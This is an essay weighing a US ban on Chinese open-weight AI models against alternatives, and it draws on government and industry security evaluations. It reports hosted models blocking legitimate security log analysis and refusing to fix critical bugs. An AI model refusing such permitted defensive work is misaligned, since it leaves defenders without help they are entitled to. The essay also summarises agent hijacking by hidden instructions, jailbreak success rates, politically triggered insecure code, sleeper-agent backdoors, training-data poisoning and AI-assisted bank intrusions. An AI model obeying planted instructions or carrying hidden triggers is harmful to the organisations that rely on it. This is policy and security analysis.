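Blocking DeepSeek's app would end the data transfers that South Korea's regulator found, for users who obeyed the ban. Banning self-hosted copies would not reduce these transfers, because those copies send no data to the developer. IANS reports that even the House committees that want restrictions accept that running the models in the United States greatly reduces the risk of user data going directly to China. A hosting ban could increase the data going to China if customers of an American provider switched to Moonshot's API.

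The US government runs Chinese model weights on its own servers when it tests them. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation did this for its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), after downloading the model from Hugging Face.

A self-hosted model can still leak data if a company uses it as an agent that reads messages, runs programs and acts on what it finds. An attacker can trick the agent into sending them data, and the attacker need not have any link to the Chinese government.

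### Hijacked agents

In agent hijacking, an attacker hides instructions in an email, website or code repository that an AI agent will read. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* summarises the best-known test, from September 2025. CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. Agents built on R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times more likely to follow the attacker's instructions than agents built on leading American models. The hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login details in a simulated workplace.

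CAISI ran the weights locally instead of using DeepSeek's API, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, so self-hosting doesn't remove this flaw. The announcement was partly promotional, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick declared that "American AI dominates". But the weights are public, so anyone who doubts the result can run a similar test.

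CAISI's later work suggests that the flaw has little to do with nationality. In July 2026 it tried 31 publicly known attacks on GLM-5.2, and none succeeded. It also used an automated system that kept inventing new attacks. GLM-5.2 withstood more of these than the other open-weight models did, though fewer than the American closed models. (This second test covered only one kind of attack, so it is weaker evidence.)

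Replacing R1-0528 with a leading American model would therefore make a company much safer against hijacking, while replacing GLM-5.2 would help far less, even though a ban on Chinese models would apply equally to both.

### Insecure code

CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) found that DeepSeek's R1 writes less secure code when a prompt touches on Chinese politics. The researchers wrote 50 coding tasks and combined each with 121 descriptions of the customer, such as "a financial institution based in Tibet". They sent every combination five times, for a total of 30,250 prompts per model. Another language model graded the security of the answers. A human checked 85 of the answers and found that the grader had identified vulnerable code with 91 percent accuracy.

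R1 produced vulnerable code 19 percent of the time when the prompt did not describe the customer, and 27.2 percent of the time when the prompt mentioned an industrial control system in Tibet. That is an increase of about 43 percent, which CrowdStrike rounds to "almost 50%".

That number comes from 250 answers, of which 68 were vulnerable. If the baseline also comes from 250 answers, chance alone would produce a gap this large in one or two of the 120 comparisons, so the result for the Tibetan control system is weak evidence by itself. The broader pattern is better evidence. CrowdStrike reports that mentions of Tibet, Uyghurs or Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, led to significantly less secure code. R1 also refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45 percent of cases, sometimes after planning the whole answer.

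CrowdStrike tested the raw weights, so a self-hosting user would get the same results. It also found the effect, often stronger, in the version of Meta's Llama that DeepSeek trained on R1's outputs. A ban that classed this model as Meta's would not cover it.

Most users would rarely encounter the problem, since few companies mention Falun Gong to a coding assistant. The 19 percent baseline rate of vulnerable code affects far more users, but CrowdStrike considered that rate normal for a model of R1's type and age. Programmers would still have to check code from any such model under a ban.

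### Hidden backdoors

A model with a backdoor behaves normally until a secret trigger appears in its input. In January 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic reported that they had trained a model to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour.

Neither CAISI nor CrowdStrike reported a deliberate backdoor in the Chinese models described here. CrowdStrike's result comes closest, but its researchers thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had trained R1 to write insecure code. They suggested that training the model to follow the Communist Party's line taught it negative associations with certain groups, and that this unintentionally affected its code.

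The failure to find a deliberate backdoor is only mildly reassuring, because CrowdStrike tried 121 descriptions and a competent spy could choose any phrase as a trigger. The House committees also warn of behaviour that ordinary evaluations may miss. But outsiders could also try to plant a backdoor, including in an American developer's model. In October 2025 Anthropic, Britain's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that 250 planted documents in the training data were enough to put a simple backdoor in models of up to 13 billion parameters.

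A ban would protect those who complied from any backdoor planted by a Chinese developer, which is at least as strong a reason for a ban as any other danger on the list. But nobody can say how likely such a backdoor is, so the case depends on how much damage it could do. To cause damage, an attacker has to get the trigger into the model's input, and the model has to control something worth attacking. An electricity company might reasonably refuse to use Chinese models because of this risk, while a restaurant that translates its menu with Qwen has almost nothing to fear.

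### Political slant

In CAISI's 2025 tests, the DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Communist Party narratives as the American models did. The announcement doesn't give the rates, so the absolute difference could be small. The former State Department official writing in Just Security adds that the slant remains in locally hosted models, and that CAISI has found that it grows with each new Chinese model. He also cites Estonia's foreign intelligence service, which found that R1 distorted facts about the Baltic states.

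A ban would reduce exposure to this political slant among people who switched to American models, though they might get a different slant. Uren (2025) discussed CrowdStrike's findings under a headline that described both DeepSeek and Elon Musk's Grok as toeing the party line. The harm also depends on the task. A slanted answer about Taiwan matters in a search engine or a school, but a model that summarises calls about late deliveries will rarely produce one. Political slant is also the reason for a ban that is most likely to fail in court.

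### Dependence and distillation

The chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on China worry that cheap models will become expensive once American companies rely on them. The committees' report points to stricter licences and to reports that Beijing has considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models.

Beijing could withhold the next version of Kimi, but it can't take back the copies already on American servers. A company that relied on them would fall behind gradually and have time to find a replacement. A sudden American ban on use would be more disruptive, because it would also apply to the copies already in use. Lawmakers could reduce the disruption with a long transition period, as the Commerce Department did for Chinese software in cars.

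The National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued an advisory on September 8, 2026 about a different harm, the alleged extraction of secrets from US AI models. They accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of "aggressive, malicious, and targeted distillation", according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). The alleged extraction goes back to at least late 2024, and MeriTalk lists versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok among the targets.

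If the accusation is right, the main victims are American developers, and the advisory is not evidence that Qwen is dangerous to the companies that run it. A ban would punish Qwen's developers only where Americans pay them, and Airbnb and DoorDash did not pay them.

Distillation may still affect the public indirectly. A third Just Security article, on how the campaigns worked, cites research suggesting that a distilled model can keep much of the original's ability while losing some of its safeguards. If the developer publishes the weights, anyone can use that ability.

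### Criminals with capable models

In the 2025 tests, R1-0528 answered 94 percent of openly malicious requests when the testers used a common jailbreak (a prompt written to get around a model's refusals), compared with 8 percent for the American models. Newer Chinese models do better on this kind of test. GLM-5.2 refused most of CAISI's 30 openly malicious requests about hacking, even with a jailbreak, but it never refused to build working attacks on software when the request didn't sound criminal.

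Anyone who has the weights can also make a model stop refusing requests. According to the House report, doing this to Z.ai's newest model costs a few thousand dollars of computing. A self-hosted model's capabilities therefore matter most. CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) jointly measured Kimi K3's in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), published on July 23, four days before Moonshot released the weights.

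The first test, ExploitBench, gives a model 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. The model has to turn each flaw into as powerful an attack as it can. Kimi K3 scored 32 percent and GLM-5.2 scored 24 percent. Kimi K3 never reached the most serious outcome, in which the attacker can run any code on the target, while the best American models reached it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

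The second test simulates a 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 machines, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the best American models. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the two strongest American models did so in six and seven of ten. The network had no defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. UK AISI and CAISI conclude that Kimi K3 can attack small, poorly defended networks by itself once somebody has given it access.

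The weaker model's safeguards did not prevent any of these attempts. The testers had switched off the American models' outer safeguards to measure their full ability, but an ordinary customer asking them for the same help would face those filters. The weaker model may therefore be more useful to a criminal.

Chinese models have also been catching up. In a separate evaluation of DeepSeek V4, CAISI estimated that the best American models tend to lead the best Chinese ones by about eight months. *Import AI 465* reports that AISI found the gap in hacking ability between open and closed models had shrunk during 2026 (Clark, 2026). According to the House report, an American developer found in September that Z.ai's newest open-weight model built complete attacks about as well as Mythos Preview. Five months earlier, Mythos Preview's developer had considered it too dangerous for general release.

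This is a serious danger to the public, but banning lawful users from running the weights would do little to reduce it. People prepared to commit serious crimes are unlikely to delete Kimi because of a new regulation, and many of them live outside the United States.

### The South Korean breaches

The attacks on South Korean banks in the autumn of 2026 are a good test of what a ban could have prevented. By October 14, regulators had counted 16 affected financial firms and about 100,000 exposed records (Park, 2026, *AI-driven cyberattacks hit 16 financial firms, expose 100,000 records*). The records included names, contact details and resident registration numbers, but regulators had found no evidence that the attacker had obtained account or card numbers.

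CrowdStrike traced the attacks to a server running ARTEX, a Chinese open-source program that looks for weaknesses in networks. Coker (2026), in *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks*, reports that ARTEX relied mainly on DeepSeek's V4.1-flash. The attacker also used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and ran some of its sessions on Z.ai's GLM-5.3 and on Grok 4.6, an American model.

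The attacker probably didn't have a copy of DeepSeek's weights. CrowdStrike thought the requests likely went through a company that resells API access, according to Bot Mutiny's *ARTEX AI and Claude Code Linked to South Korea Bank Hacks* (2026). An American ban on hosting or self-hosting would have affected the reseller or the attacker only if one of them was in the United States.

CrowdStrike believed, with moderate confidence, that the attacker spoke Chinese and wanted money. One Claude Code session contained personal details pointing to a city in Guangdong, but they were inconsistent, giving the same person two ages (Lee, *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks*, 2026). Lim Jong-in, a security professor at Korea University, warned against blaming China based on the tool alone, since anyone can download and modify some Chinese models. He estimated that human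 hackers would have needed weeks or months to do what the attacker did in days (Lee, *How AI emerged as new threat in Korea's bank hacking crisis*, 2026).

Nobody has shown how much of that speed came from DeepSeek's model. The attacker had at least two other models available, one of them American. The banks' weak defences also made the attack easier. Regulators inspected 555 financial firms and found deficiencies at 130, including missing security updates and no round-the-clock monitoring. Fixing these would help against attackers regardless of which model they use, or whether they use one at all.

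After the attacks, the developer of ARTEX stopped updating it and closed its source code (AsiaOne's *Chinese developer makes ARTEX AI agent closed-source after Korean bank hack*, 2026). This does not affect copies that people already have. South Korea's financial regulator wants banks to use more AI to defend themselves, and is considering loosening the rules that separate their networks from the internet so that they can use outside AI services.

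### What defenders would lose

Hugging Face's investigation of the July 2026 break-in shows how a ban could weaken defence. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company had to reconstruct the attack from a log of more than 17,000 events. Hosted models' filters blocked the work because the log was full of real attack commands and the filters could not tell a victim from an attacker. The company ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines instead, which kept the stolen credentials in the log within the company and finished in hours an analysis that would usually take days.

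This is one company's account, and an American open-weight model might have done the job too. Hugging Face said the episode was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. It advised having a capable model ready on one's own machines before an attack. Judging by CAISI's assessment, GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model available when Hugging Face needed one.

A security specialist also told SC Media that he still used an older Claude model because newer ones increasingly blocked legitimate analysis. David Sacks said that Kimi K3 had fixed 15 critical security bugs that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models refused to work on (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Developers of closed models could partly solve this problem by verifying customers' identities and relaxing the filters for known defenders.

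CAISI criticised GLM-5.2 for handling attack code rather than refusing it, the same behaviour that helped Hugging Face. This behaviour helps both defenders and criminals, but only defenders would stop using the model because of a ban.

### Price and competition

At January 2026 prices, a company that used 10 billion tokens a month would pay $12,000 for Kimi K2.5 and $48,100 for GPT-5.2. The difference might matter more to a startup than to a bank.

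Chinese models are not always cheaper for a given task. In CAISI's 2025 evaluation, one American model cost 35 percent less on average than DeepSeek's best model for similar performance on 13 benchmarks. A model with a low price per token can be expensive if it uses many more tokens to reach an answer. Some companies might therefore save money by switching to American models, but they can do that without a ban.

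The loss of competition is harder to quantify. Sacks said the leading closed developers already form a duopoly in AI model revenue. If customers could no longer threaten to switch to Kimi, those developers would have less reason to keep prices down. American open-weight models would still provide some competition, though the House committees concede that none yet offers the price and performance customers want.

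### When hidden use would outweigh the benefit

Critics argue that a ban would displace use instead of ending it. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), a paper on restricting open models, makes this argument. Some users would switch to lawful models and become safer, but others would hide their use and become less safe. A simple mathematical model shows how many people would have to comply for a ban to improve safety.

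Let each user's risk before the ban be 1. A share c of users comply and switch to substitutes with relative risk s. The remaining users hide their use, at relative risk m. The average risk after the ban is

R = cs + (1 − c)m

The ban helps users if R is below 1. When m is above 1 and s is below 1, this happens only if

c > (m − 1) / (m − s)

If substitutes carry 40 percent of the original risk and hidden use carries 150 percent, at least 45 percent of users (0.5 / 1.1) must comply for the ban to reduce overall risk. If those figures are 70 and 200 percent, the threshold rises to 77 percent (1 / 1.3). These inputs are illustrative, since nobody has measured either of them for a ban on weights.

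| Share who comply | Average risk if s = 0.4 and m = 1.5 | Average risk if s = 0.7 and m = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.17 | 1.61 |
| 60% | 0.84 | 1.22 |
| 90% | 0.51 | 0.83 |

The displacement argument depends heavily on m, and there are reasons to expect it to exceed 1. Employees who run a banned model won't ask the security department to check it. They may download it from an obscure mirror where someone has tampered with the files. If something goes wrong, they have a reason not to report it.

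A company that already runs Qwen on a well-protected server could carry on as before, with its risk staying close to 1, the level before the ban. If m, the relative risk for users who don't comply, were 1.1 and s, the relative risk for those who do, were 0.7, the ban would lower average risk as long as more than 25 percent of users complied. If m were 1 or less, any compliance would help. For data sent to China, m could even fall below 1, because someone who lost access to DeepSeek's app might start running the weights privately.

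The value of s depends on the danger and the model. CAISI's hijacking result implies an s of about 0.08 (one twelfth) for a company that moved from R1-0528 to a leading American model. It would be much closer to 1 for a company that moved from GLM-5.2. If the substitutes were no safer than the banned model and hidden use was riskier than open use, no level of compliance would make the ban worthwhile.

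Earlier app bans suggest that most customers of a hosting provider would move to a lawful rival, but they are much weaker evidence about companies with their own servers. A simple count of users could also be misleading. If the 40 percent of users who complied held 90 percent of the sensitive data, the ban would protect far more than the count suggests. Large companies with lawyers are probably more likely both to comply and to hold such data, which weakens the displacement argument somewhat.

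The formula covers only users' own risk. A ban could lower R and still leave the public worse off if criminals kept their models while companies like Hugging Face lost theirs.

### Testing all capable models

One alternative is to test every sufficiently capable model, wherever it was made, and let companies offer only those that pass. The Just Security commentary *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* proposes testing for risks from hacking, biological weapons and loss of human control. An industry body under government supervision could run the tests, as Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has suggested, or CAISI could supervise a network of auditors.

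This would target demonstrated flaws more precisely than a ban, since GLM-5.2 might pass a hijacking test that R1 would fail. It would be no better than a ban at reaching self-hosting users or criminals, because the government would still have to enforce it through hubs and hosting providers.

The proposal also doesn't resolve a difficulty with testing open-weight models. Testers could examine a model with its safeguards in place, but a criminal can remove those safeguards afterwards. If testers remove the safeguards first, the most capable open-weight models may all fail, including American ones. The rule would then restrict open weights in general, which the administration says it doesn't want.

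The former State Department official would start with published tests and voluntary standards, and use the ICTS rules only where the results justified it. He thinks $60 million a year would pay for regular testing. The joint assessment of Kimi K3 was finished a week after the model's release. By contrast, CAISI tested R1 within a week in 2025, but the results went unpublished for months because, he writes, the department's leaders could not decide what to do. Publishing the results would help companies choose safer models even if the government restricted nothing. But he expects no Chinese model to come close to passing. If he is right, his standards could work much like a hosting ban, though with better evidence behind it.

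### Limits for sensitive uses

The government could instead keep Chinese models out of places where a hidden flaw would do the most damage, as the House chairmen propose. This approach suits the fear of backdoors, because electricity companies would avoid a small and unknown chance of disaster while restaurants could still use the models. It would also affect fairly few organisations, many of which regulators already inspect.

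The former official points out that the boundary is unstable, because code written by a startup may later end up with a defence contractor. A rule could require the contractor to check such code carefully, which it should do anyway. Tracing which model had helped to write each line would be much harder.

### American open-weight models

The remaining proposal is to give users something better to switch to. The House chairmen listed an American alternative first among their groups of recommendations. A good substitute raises c without penalties, because people who prefer the lawful model have no reason to hide. It might also lower s if its developer took security seriously. Companies could still download and inspect the substitute, and Hugging Face could have used such a model in July.

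An American alternative would have to be good and cheap to displace Qwen, and several American developers already publish weights without having done so. Public money might help, but Chinese developers also receive state support and could cut their prices further. An American model would not stop criminals either, since they could remove its safeguards just as easily, and a more capable model would be more useful to them.
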